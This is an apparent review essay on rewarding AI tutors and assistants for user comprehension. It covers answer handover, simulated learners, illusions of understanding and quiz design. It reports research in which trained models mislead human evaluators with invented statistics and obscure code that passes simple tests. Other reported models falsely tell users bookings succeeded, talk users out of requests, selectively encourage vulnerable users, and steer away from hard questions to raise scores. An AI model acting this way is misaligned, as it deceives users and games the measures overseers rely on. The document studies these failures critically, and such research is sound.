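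The 13% handover rate probably understates the trained tutor's true tendency. When the tutor's words stayed visible at test time, the trained tutor often used up its allowance on hidden reasoning. About 27% of its turns reached the student empty, so they couldn't hand over anything, and 40% of its conversations hit the length limit before they had finished. The untrained tutor's 17% is even less informative, because 70% of its turns were empty. Without these two rows, handover still varies from 31% to 61% while the gain stays about the same.

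The transfer question failed to separate telling from teaching because the variants keep the structure of the original problem. The thirty-point example in the theory section assumed that a drilled answer is useless on a new transfer question, but here a student that has copied the steps for 85,085 into its own turns can run them again on 34,034. Macina and colleagues report that their student levels off at a gain of about 0.24 whether it constructs the solution or copies it. Much of the gain doesn't come from the tutor. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handed over the solution in 93% of conversations, and the student still gained 0.14.

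Telling thus stopped raising the reward, but it didn't lower the reward either, so nothing in the reward discouraged it. The gates penalize it, and without them handover doubled. Testing the student on an unseen variant matters too, since handover rose to 47% when the test used the original problem, even with both gates in place. This is probably because a copied solution helps the student more on the original problem, so a handover that the judge misses earns a higher reward.

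The full design mostly did better on the outside ratings, which suggests that the extra conditions improved more than the numbers they target. The exception is Eedi, where the version without gates did slightly better against human teachers. All of these comparisons use one training run per version, at one model size. The published uncertainty ranges cover the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, so the gap between 78% and 65% is less certain than it looks. The doubling of handover is harder to attribute to chance, but it may not carry over to larger models. At 27 billion parameters, the full design handed over the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training.

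Training also changed that larger tutor's mix of teaching moves. Requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and guiding questions from 23.2% to 41.4%, although neither was part of the reward. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and asking the student to work independently fell to 0.0%.

A good tutor gradually steps back so that the student can manage alone. The benefit appears over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one, with the test straight after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will shift away from whatever isn't measured, as it did here. The tutor broke no rules and revealed no answers, and both gates would pass it. This shift became visible only after someone sorted the tutor's moves into categories, a method that can also serve as an audit. For a patient who will have to manage a drug at home for years, learning to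 cope without the AI may be the most useful part of the lesson.

### Why the same model scored 29% and 93%

The two papers report very different rates of giving away answers for the same model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave away the answer in 29.3% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues found that it did so in 92.9%. Macina and colleagues also tested the tutor trained in the earlier work and found that it gave away the answer in 82.8% of conversations, compared with the 5.4% to 25.1% that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported for versions trained with a penalty. Macina and colleagues don't state which penalty their tested tutor had, so the untrained model allows a more direct comparison.

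Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in definitions. The 2025 judge rejected a tutor that gave the full answer at the start, revealed all the key steps in one message, or walked through the solution without involving the student. It allowed a tutor to clarify and correct along the way. The 2026 judge rejects any tutor that names the key method before the student has attempted something, even if the hint is phrased as a question. For example, it would reject a tutor that opens by asking what the student gets on factoring out x, because the question already names the method. The 2025 judge could have accepted this as a guiding question.

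The judge of the test conversations also changed, from Gemma 3 27B in 2025 to the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The instructions to the tutor and student changed too, and in the later work the student always spoke first. Neither paper runs both judges on the same conversations, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

A handover rate therefore depends on both the tutor and the judge. Tutors can be compared only under the same judge and the same rule, and a rate of 5% is not reassuring without knowing what the judge does not flag. The choice of judge matters even more when its verdict is part of the reward, because the tutor then learns to avoid what that judge counts as a handover. For example, a tutor penalized for stating answers can learn never to state one but to ask questions so narrow that the student only has to do the arithmetic.

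A tutor trained on one model's ratings can also improve by another model's ratings. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on ratings of whole conversations from their own grading model. Training raised that model's score for avoiding handover from 63.8 to 89.3 out of 100, a gain of 25.5 points. The score from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, rose from 41.1 to 76.5, a gain of 35.4 points. The gap between the two models' scores was wider before training, so the gap that remained doesn't by itself show that training inflated the grading model's score. For Socratic guidance, which means leading the student by questions, the gain was smaller by Gemini's ratings (4.2 points) than by the grading model's (9.5 points).

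Chang and colleagues also asked experienced teachers to choose the better conversation in each of 300 pairs, and compared their choices with those of seven grading models. The models agreed with the teachers 46% to 82% of the time. The weakest did no better than chance, so a penalty for bad teaching may not reflect teaching quality if the grading model is poorly chosen.

### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

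A more realistic simulated student might provide a better reward. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated learners from the records of real chess players, mathematics students and people learning to write English. They first trained a model on the pooled records of many learners in a subject, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. In chess, these copies predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its instructions.

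The simulators also had to respond to teaching. After reading a tutor's comment on a bad move, the chess simulators switched to the correct move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This figure doesn't measure realism, because a language model wrote the chess comments, so the real players never saw them, and the target was the move that a chess engine had picked in advance. A simulated player that followed every hint perfectly would score 100%, which no human player would do. Yang and colleagues want responsiveness because a tutor can't learn from a student that ignores all guidance, but the resulting student may be easier to teach than the person it imitates.

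They then trained a chess tutor against the pooled simulator. Each round started from a position where a real player had made a mistake. The tutor commented, the simulator chose a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measured how much better that move was than the player's. The researchers multiplied this improvement by two other scores, one rating whether the comment followed the intended teaching style and one penalising comments that misdescribed the board, for instance by naming the wrong square. For comparison, they trained another tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student and kept a third without reinforcement learning.

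The simulator retries the same position with the tutor's comment in view, so this is again a same-problem retest. Naming the best move should therefore raise the measured improvement, though the style score may discourage naming the move when the intended style is Socratic.

Eight competitive chess players rated comments from all three tutors without knowing which was which, producing 74 sets of ratings. They found no seriously misleading error in 90.5% of the comments from the tutor trained on the new simulator, 75.7% from the tutor without reinforcement learning and 71.6% from the one trained on GPT-5.4. In the same order, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 3.31, 2.99 and 3.08 for guidance, and 3.93, 2.80 and 2.42 for fit to a student who likes Socratic teaching.

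The simulator may explain only part of the advantage over the tutor trained on GPT-5.4. That tutor was trained without the two extra scores, which roughly target two of the things raters were asked about, accuracy and teaching style. The advantage is much smaller on guidance, which neither score matches as directly. Yang and colleagues reply that the extra scores depend on access to the simulator's internal states, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a good practical argument for their method, but it doesn't show how much a realistic student contributes by itself.

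The tutor trained on GPT-5.4 made slightly less accurate comments than the tutor without reinforcement learning, though its guidance rating was slightly higher. If each tutor received 74 ratings, the drop in accuracy amounts to three comments and could be due to chance. But the reward is a reason to expect such a drop, because a false remark about the board is rewarded as much as a true one if the simulated student then finds a better move.

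The human study collected ratings of comments but did not measure learning. No player received lessons from the three tutors and then took a test, so we can't tell from the ratings whose students would play better a month later.

### How simulated learners differ from people

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies, only ten of which measured human learning directly. They list five recurring hazards of simulated learners, all of which make a tutor look better than it is.

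Fake confusion occurs when a model that can solve the problem acts out a mistake and drops it at the first hint, which makes almost any tutor appear to teach well. Both mathematics experiments limit this by using a small model that actually fails on most of the problems and isn't scripted to make particular mistakes.

Competence or answer leakage occurs when a simulated learner's replies draw on knowledge it shouldn't have. A model told to play a beginner still has whatever it learned in training. Something similar may explain why some tutors earned rewards with empty turns, since the student improved just by making more attempts.

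Profile leakage can occur when the simulator works from a written description of the student. If the description mentions that she confuses area with perimeter, the simulated student may announce this in her first message. A real student usually doesn't know she is confusing them, and discovering this is a large part of the tutor's job.

Evaluation becomes circular when the simulator and the judge share information or biases. In Chang and colleagues' work, the grading model uses the same record of what the student has mastered that drives the simulated student's behaviour. If that record is wrong about how people learn, the student and the grade will be wrong in the same way, and the tutor's score won't reveal the error.

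The fifth hazard is mismatched learning dynamics, where the simulated student learns at a different speed or from different things than a person would. Adak and colleagues single it out as directly supported by comparisons with real learners.

A simulated student used to train a tutor needs to change as a person would when the tutor does something different. It is easy to check whether the student's replies look real, but a convincing reply to one message is only weak evidence that it would change in this way. Human experts told real students' replies from those of Chang and colleagues' simulator 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adak and colleagues regard such surface plausibility as the weakest form of validation. Testing the tutor on other simulated students helps somewhat. The tutor from *PEARL* kept an advantage of 11 to 15 points over its untrained version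 with each of three simulators, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of one. All three are built on language models, though, and may share the same departures from human behaviour.

A frozen model does not learn in the ordinary sense, because its parameters do not change during the lesson. Its reported learning gain is the effect of having extra text to read. That gain lasts exactly as long as the conversation stays in the model's context, so there is no point in giving it a delayed test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer and that they have not validated their method with real students.

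This affects how far the main result of Macina and colleagues extends to people. Their simulated student gained equally from copying a solution and from constructing one. People probably don't, since the educational research the paper draws on finds that they retain much less of what they passively read than of what they produce themselves. A transfer test might therefore penalise handing over answers to human learners, even though it did not with Llama. The result is a strong warning to developers who train on simulated learners, but a weaker one about tests on people. The finding from the same-problem retest applies more readily to people, since a person who has just read the solution can also copy it down.

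Simulated students also tolerate long conversations. Before Chang and colleagues added a length penalty, training increased their tutor's conversations from about 7 rounds to nearly 17, while the grading model's scores rose. The simulated student stayed to the end each time, but a frightened patient or a teenager with other homework might have stopped reading after the fifth round.

These experiments also can't produce every failure that a comprehension reward might cause. The developers chose the test problems, so the tutors could not steer the questions. None of the rewards included a self-rating, and a simulated student's self-rating would reveal little about how well people feel they understand.

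## Experiments on whether people understand or only feel that they do

Only experiments on people can show whether an AI system leaves its users more confident than they should be. Psychologists were running experiments on this kind of overconfidence well before chatbots existed.

### How well people judge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Their participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper or a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that each participant then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an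 expert's explanation and rated the items again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items.

People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. A hard writing task might lower people's confidence in general, but that would not explain this difference. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, again found that people overestimated their understanding of devices, in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants.

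One proposed cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The patient with the blood thinner could make the same mistake, rating her understanding of the drug at 6 out of 7 because she knows to take one tablet every evening, even though she could not say why the drug makes a fall on the stairs more dangerous.

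A developer using such ratings as a reward would normally ask for them right after the AI's explanation, before the patient has tried to explain anything herself, which is when the illusion is strongest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* conjectures that AI will make the illusion worse, because people may count information they could easily ask for as their own knowledge and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

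Students can also misjudge which of two lessons taught them more. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory college physics. In the passive class, an experienced and highly rated instructor lectured. In the active class, students worked in groups and then got feedback. Both classes used the same content and handouts, the researchers assigned students at random, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. Each student attended one class of each kind, according to *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, a post on the university teaching blog Meristem. Students learned more from the active class but felt that they had learned less.

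According to The Hechinger Report, some students later said in interviews that the active class felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their errors. These complaints are about the effort of learning, and a good lecture requires less of it from students. *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019), a Harvard news story on the experiment, suggests that this reaction could help explain why student evaluations seem uncorrelated with learning.

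The experiment covers one subject, and students in the active class still felt they had learned something. It doesn't show that pleasant teaching is bad. But a model trained on those students' ratings would have moved towards lecturing, and the developer couldn't have detected the problem from the ratings.

### What training on approval did to human judgement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train the language model to increase that predicted approval. The researchers describe their study as the first systematic one of models that learn to mislead real people without anyone intending it.

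In the reading task, which used the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A human evaluator saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, which used problems from the APPS collection, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming task had ten, who were students with Python experience. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

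Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated human judgements of arguments about such passages. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The researchers then compared each trained model with its earlier version on 250 questions per task. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counted only on questions that both versions got wrong.

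| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming, a relative increase of about 60% in each. After the first kind of training, people with the passage in front of them picked the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

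Evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

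The trained reading model got better at defending wrong answers. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained version argued consistently for one answer, citing invented statistics and selecting passages that seemed to support it. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code that people found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and the code passed them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

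Wen and colleagues also used the same training method to reward models for correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This matters for comprehension rewards because it suggests that the harm came mainly from rewarding persuasion, not from the training method.

Even an objective reward is not enough if it covers too little. The programming reward didn't come from human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the collection. The result resembled teaching to the test. The model also learned to pass simple tests it had never seen, which is why evaluators who wrote their own tests were fooled too.

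The study is limited by its small models (7 billion parameters) and its three-minute reading time. Few people can read passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) that quickly, so the readers had to rely on the models' arguments. They might have caught many more errors with an hour each. They also judged answers rather than rating their own understanding. Still, approval and self-rated understanding both measure how convincing an explanation seems to the person who receives it, and someone asking an AI about a long document often has no more time than these readers did.

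Developers may not notice the problem by reading a few examples, since the same arguments can persuade them too. An automatic detector based on a model's internal activity was also not much better than guessing on these models, though it had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

### The explanation people found most helpful

Training for user approval has also caused problems in deployed systems. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Later experiments have looked more closely at how explanations affect people's judgement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. It also cites a 2025 study by Jessica Bo and others that tested several ways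 to reduce overreliance. People relied less on AI advice, but no more appropriately.

Palod and colleagues' own experiment compared different kinds of explanation. They took problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who knew some science but could rarely solve such problems. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the text the model had generated while working on the problem (its reasoning trace), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

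| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Rated explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

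The last column is a measure of felt understanding, because the question was whether the explanation had helped the person understand how the AI reached its answer. People gave the highest ratings to the one-sided argument. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it afterwards to defend an answer that already existed, so it was not a record of how R1 reached anything. The reasoning trace at least came from R1's own run, and people rated it lowest. (Palod and colleagues warn that traces may not reflect the model's real computation either.)

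A developer who chose among these four styles by helpfulness would pick the one-sided argument, even though its readers accepted the most wrong answers. Readers of the two-sided version rejected wrong answers most often.

The evidence for a difference in helpfulness ratings is stronger than the evidence for a difference in catching errors. Each group made about 200 helpfulness ratings, and the 26.5-point gap between the one-sided argument and the trace is far too large to put down to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap between two groups would have to be roughly 14 points before chance became unlikely to explain it, and the largest was 11. The two-sided explanation may well help people catch errors, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

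Some of the paper's stronger claims don't follow from its own figures. According to its introduction, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But the paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers and many more right ones. Their overall accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the answer-only group's, so the argument may have informed them a little as well as persuading them.

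The relation between helpfulness ratings and accuracy also varied with the kind of explanation. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. They judged correctly more often, 66.7% of the time, when they called it unhelpful. For the two-sided explanation the pattern was reversed, with 64.0% correct after a "helpful" rating and 50.9% otherwise. A developer therefore couldn't correct self-ratings with a standard discount for overconfidence, because the size and even the direction of the correction would depend on the kind of explanation the model had learned to give.

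### What a study of self-ratings can establish

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, recorded only how well people felt they understood. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain a model's predictions, for example by showing which facts about a patient raised her predicted risk of death. Everyone saw each chart both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order of the two versions was random. After each version, participants rated from 1 to 5 the statements that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

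With the explanations, average self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These understanding ratings rose for all seven charts, and a separate group of 63 people who read explanations by the older GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but the results were similar among those 75. This is good evidence that the explanations caused the ratings to rise, and that the effect didn't depend on one unusual chart or one particular model.

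The results from Truss and colleagues do not show whether anyone became better at reading a chart. The researchers note that the results could reflect either a real gain in understanding or an illusion of one, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Asking one question about each chart, such as which fact lowered this patient's predicted risk, would have helped to distinguish the two. The same doubt applies when patients rate their own understanding of a consent form.

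More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. Truss and colleagues calculated that the rise in self-rated understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. One would expect this result whether people trusted the model more because they understood it better or fluent text made them more inclined to agree with both statements. The researchers varied the explanation but not the understanding, so they acknowledge that the calculation does not establish a causal mechanism.

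Another possible cause is that GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any relevant accuracy improvements in its explanations and to end with how the chart helps real users. For a chart that marked suspected faults on a circuit board, it wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after reading that without understanding the chart any better. Self-rated understanding also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

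### Simpler texts and a four-point gain

Felt and actual understanding can also rise together. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini models to rewrite difficult passages without losing information. They tested the rewrites on 4,563 people, using 31 texts on subjects from medicine to law, and excluded anyone with a background in the text's subject. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

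People who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for those who read the simplified version, a difference of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest for medical research papers, at 14.6 points, followed by 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. When people could no longer look back at the text, scores fell by up to about nine points in both groups, but a gap of about four points remained.

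This rise is probably not score inflation, because the automated tuning of the system did not use quiz scores. The researchers improved the model's instructions over 824 rounds, and in each round other Gemini models scored the rewrites for readability and for lost, added or distorted information. Readers' results in three smaller pilot studies did help guide the model's development. But the people who wrote the final quiz hadn't seen the rewrites of those texts, and the researchers used the main trial's scores only to check the finished system. The trial shows that AI explanations can help readers, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer ran another 824 rounds to raise the quiz score itself.

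Guidroz and colleagues caution that their questions may not have been challenging enough to capture the full depth of understanding. Average scores stayed below 50%, so the quiz was not easy, but its questions were limited in what they tested. The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, asked what happens to the lungs in a certain disease "according to the passage". The original text says that lung volumes are "unexpectedly preserved" while gas exchange "is impaired", and the rewrite says much the same in plainer words. A correct answer shows that the reader followed the sentence, but not that she could use the idea in a new case.

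Confidence also rose by 0.24 on a 5-point scale, and perceived ease rose by 0.33. Readers of the simplified texts on biology and on literature and philosophy became significantly more confident, but Guidroz and colleagues do not list either subject among those where scores improved. They conclude that a rise in confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension and that researchers need to measure both.

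### Training explanations on what people decide

The most direct evidence in favour of an objective reward comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to write explanations that help people make correct decisions, whether or not people like the explanations. They cite earlier work by Zana Buçinca and others in which the design that helped people most received the least favourable ratings.

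The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. Each explanation was a list of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", and was not allowed to give a verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

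Shu and colleagues then fitted a simulator to these decisions. Given a post and a set of hints, it predicts how likely a person is to answer "AI". On posts not used in the fitting, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, close to the 72.9% that the researchers estimate is the best possible without knowing who is answering. Without the hints, its accuracy fell to 60.8%, so it had learned something about how wording affects people.

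Finally, they used the simulator to train the open model Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. The main part of the reward for each set of hints was

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

where q is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person will answer correctly. Hints that give people a 90% chance earn about 0.89, hints that leave them guessing earn 0.31, and hints that mislead nine people in ten earn −1.30. Misleading people thus costs more than helping them gains. Smaller penalties discouraged long hints and kept the model close to its original behaviour.

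Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to receive hints from one of four trained models and collected the 7,455 decisions they made on new posts. The accuracies below are estimates adjusted for differences between posts and between participants.

| What training rewarded | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted by a simulator of real people | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted by a simulator of an AI playing people | 55.1% |
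| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% |
| Another AI's preference between explanations | 51.0% |

The 63.7% is more fairly compared with the best rival in the trial, which it beat by 8.6 points, than with the earlier 51.3%, which came from a phase of the study with different posts and no random assignment. A gain of 8.6 points is still substantial on a hard task. Because an AI supplied the preferences behind the last row, the trial doesn't test a reward based on people's own ratings.

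The 55.1% result supports the worries about simulated learners. The AI that stood in for the volunteers judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, while real people given the same kind of hints judged about 51% correctly. The AI could probably already recognise AI-written text, so its decisions revealed little about which hints a person needs.

It is less clear how much the 63.7% reflects understanding, because hints can convey a verdict without stating one. Shu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint to notice the "neatly balanced" contrast suggests a machine, while a hint to notice the "informal emotive language" suggests a person. People seem to take such cues. In the first phase, they recognised AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to AI-like features and 37.3% when the hints pointed to human ones.

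The reward doesn't depend on whether people learn to recognise AI writing or simply pick up the model's opinion from its choice of adjectives. Passing on an opinion could work well, because the version of the model trained to give its own verdicts was right about 86% of the time. This would be a subtle form of answer handover, and a rule against stating the verdict wouldn't catch it. Shu and colleagues' main comparison measures accuracy with the hints on screen, so it doesn't show which is happening. Researchers could test this by removing the hints after fifty posts and checking whether people who had good hints do better on new posts than people who had poor ones.

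That may be enough for someone who only needs to decide correctly today. It is weaker evidence that she understands, or could tell when the model is wrong.

### Which rewards invite flattery

Training on self-ratings gives a model the most direct incentive to flatter people about their understanding, because anything that makes a person feel surer earns a higher reward, whether or not she has learned something. The patient who hears "you've clearly got the hang of this" may raise her rating from 5 to 6 without learning anything about her drug. None of these experiments trained a model on self-rated understanding and then tested what its users knew, so the size of the effect is unknown. The reasons to expect the effect are Wen and colleagues' results with approval and how easily people's ratings diverge from their performance. A developer could reduce the problem by asking for the rating only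 after the patient has tried to explain the drug herself, when the illusion of explanatory depth has partly worn off, but reassurance would still raise ratings.

A graded teach-back is a better starting point because trying to explain something exposes the illusion of understanding it, but the grader can still be misled. Wen and colleagues' readers had the source in front of them and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments had become consistent. A grader who hears a patient repeat a model's fluent phrases is in a similar position. The grader would do better to check specific causal steps and to ask about something the patient didn't rehearse in the conversation. Good explanations are also difficult to collect. In their pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that many paid participants' written answers were too short to assess, and a model trained on such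 answers might learn mainly to elicit longer ones.

Objective quizzes give a model the least incentive to flatter users, because feeling sure doesn't make a wrong answer right. The results from Wen and colleagues' models trained on correctness and Shu and colleagues' trained hints both support using quizzes over other measures, although a model can still raise scores by drilling users, covering only what is tested or hinting at answers. Quizzes also don't discourage overconfidence. If two patients each answer five of ten questions correctly, the model earns the same reward for both, even if one is unsure and will call the pharmacist while the other is certain and won't.

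## Experiments on systems that influence what is asked

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the questions or problems. A deployed assistant would often have some influence over what people ask, what they practise or what the quiz contains.

No study has yet trained a model on real users' comprehension and found that it steers their questions. The closest evidence comes from models trained on user approval, models that write their own tests, and tutors that choose exercises.

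### Three routes to an easier test

An assistant can influence what a user asks. Suppose the patient with the irregular heartbeat asks, "How do I know whether the risk of bleeding is worth it for me?" The assistant replies, "That's a complicated one, and your doctor will have thought about it. Shall we go over what to do if you miss a tablet?" "Yes," she says, "I do forget things." The assistant tells her to take a missed tablet as soon as she remembers that day, and never to take a double dose. She thanks it and doesn't return to her first question.

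The advice about missed tablets is useful, and the assistant told her nothing obviously false. As in the earlier ibuprofen example, the detour raises the assistant's score if the quiz comes from the transcript. It lowers the score if a doctor wrote the quiz in advance and asked about weighing the two risks.

An assistant can also choose the topics or exercises. A tutor rewarded for the share of exercises its students get right can raise that share by setting easier ones.

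Finally, the AI can influence the quiz itself, either by writing the questions or by supplying the conversation from which another system writes them. Suppose a conversation about the drug could cover six topics, and patients answer 90% of questions correctly on four of them and 40% on the other two. A quiz on all six would give an average of 73%. Explaining the two hard topics well enough to raise their scores to 60% would bring the average to 80%. Keeping them out of the conversation, and therefore out of the quiz, would bring it to 90%, so training would favour avoiding the hard topics over explaining them well.

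### A recommender that changes its readers

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early account of the general problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The paper gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning to predict better, or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Such shifts aren't always bad. An effective collision warning system also changes its own inputs, because drivers crash less.

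Krueger and colleagues found that whether a system exploits its influence on later inputs depends on the training method as well as the reward. In one test, a system chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round, so the system should always have defected, and with the basic training method it almost always did. The researchers then trained several copies at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The systems now often cooperated, giving up points to make the next round more rewarding, because the selection among copies rewarded this even though each copy's own training did not.

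Developers of AI assistants also select among versions. A team that keeps whichever version has the highest average quiz score over a month will favour one that makes confused users stop coming back, even if each conversation's reward depends only on its own quiz.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing a story increased a reader's interest in similar stories, and readers who liked what they saw returned more often. Over 20 trials, selection among copies made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Selection increased the shift in interests only once accuracy passed 60%; below that, interests shifted less than under ordinary training. A developer who checked an early, less accurate version might therefore find nothing wrong.

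The researchers tried to remedy this by rotating the systems through copies of the environment, so that no system benefited from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. The experiments show how steering can arise, but they can't establish how often it would, because all the readers were simulated, the networks were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers had built the possibility of a shift into the environment.

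### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied steering in conversations by training the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

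The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It avoided a bad rating by changing a request it couldn't fulfil, much as the assistant in the invented conversation avoided a hard question by offering an easier one. A filter for false statements would catch little in either case.

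In another task, the researchers simulated therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. A model trained on comprehension scores might similarly steer only the users who give up on a question easily, which would barely change its average behaviour.

No real users took part in this study, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which misbehaviour would be rewarded. The model took only one or two turns in each conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The choice of reward also matters, because a false reassurance can earn a thumbs-up but doesn't help anyone answer a quiz question. Talking a user out of asking a hard question could raise both approval ratings and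 quiz scores if the quiz leaves that question out.

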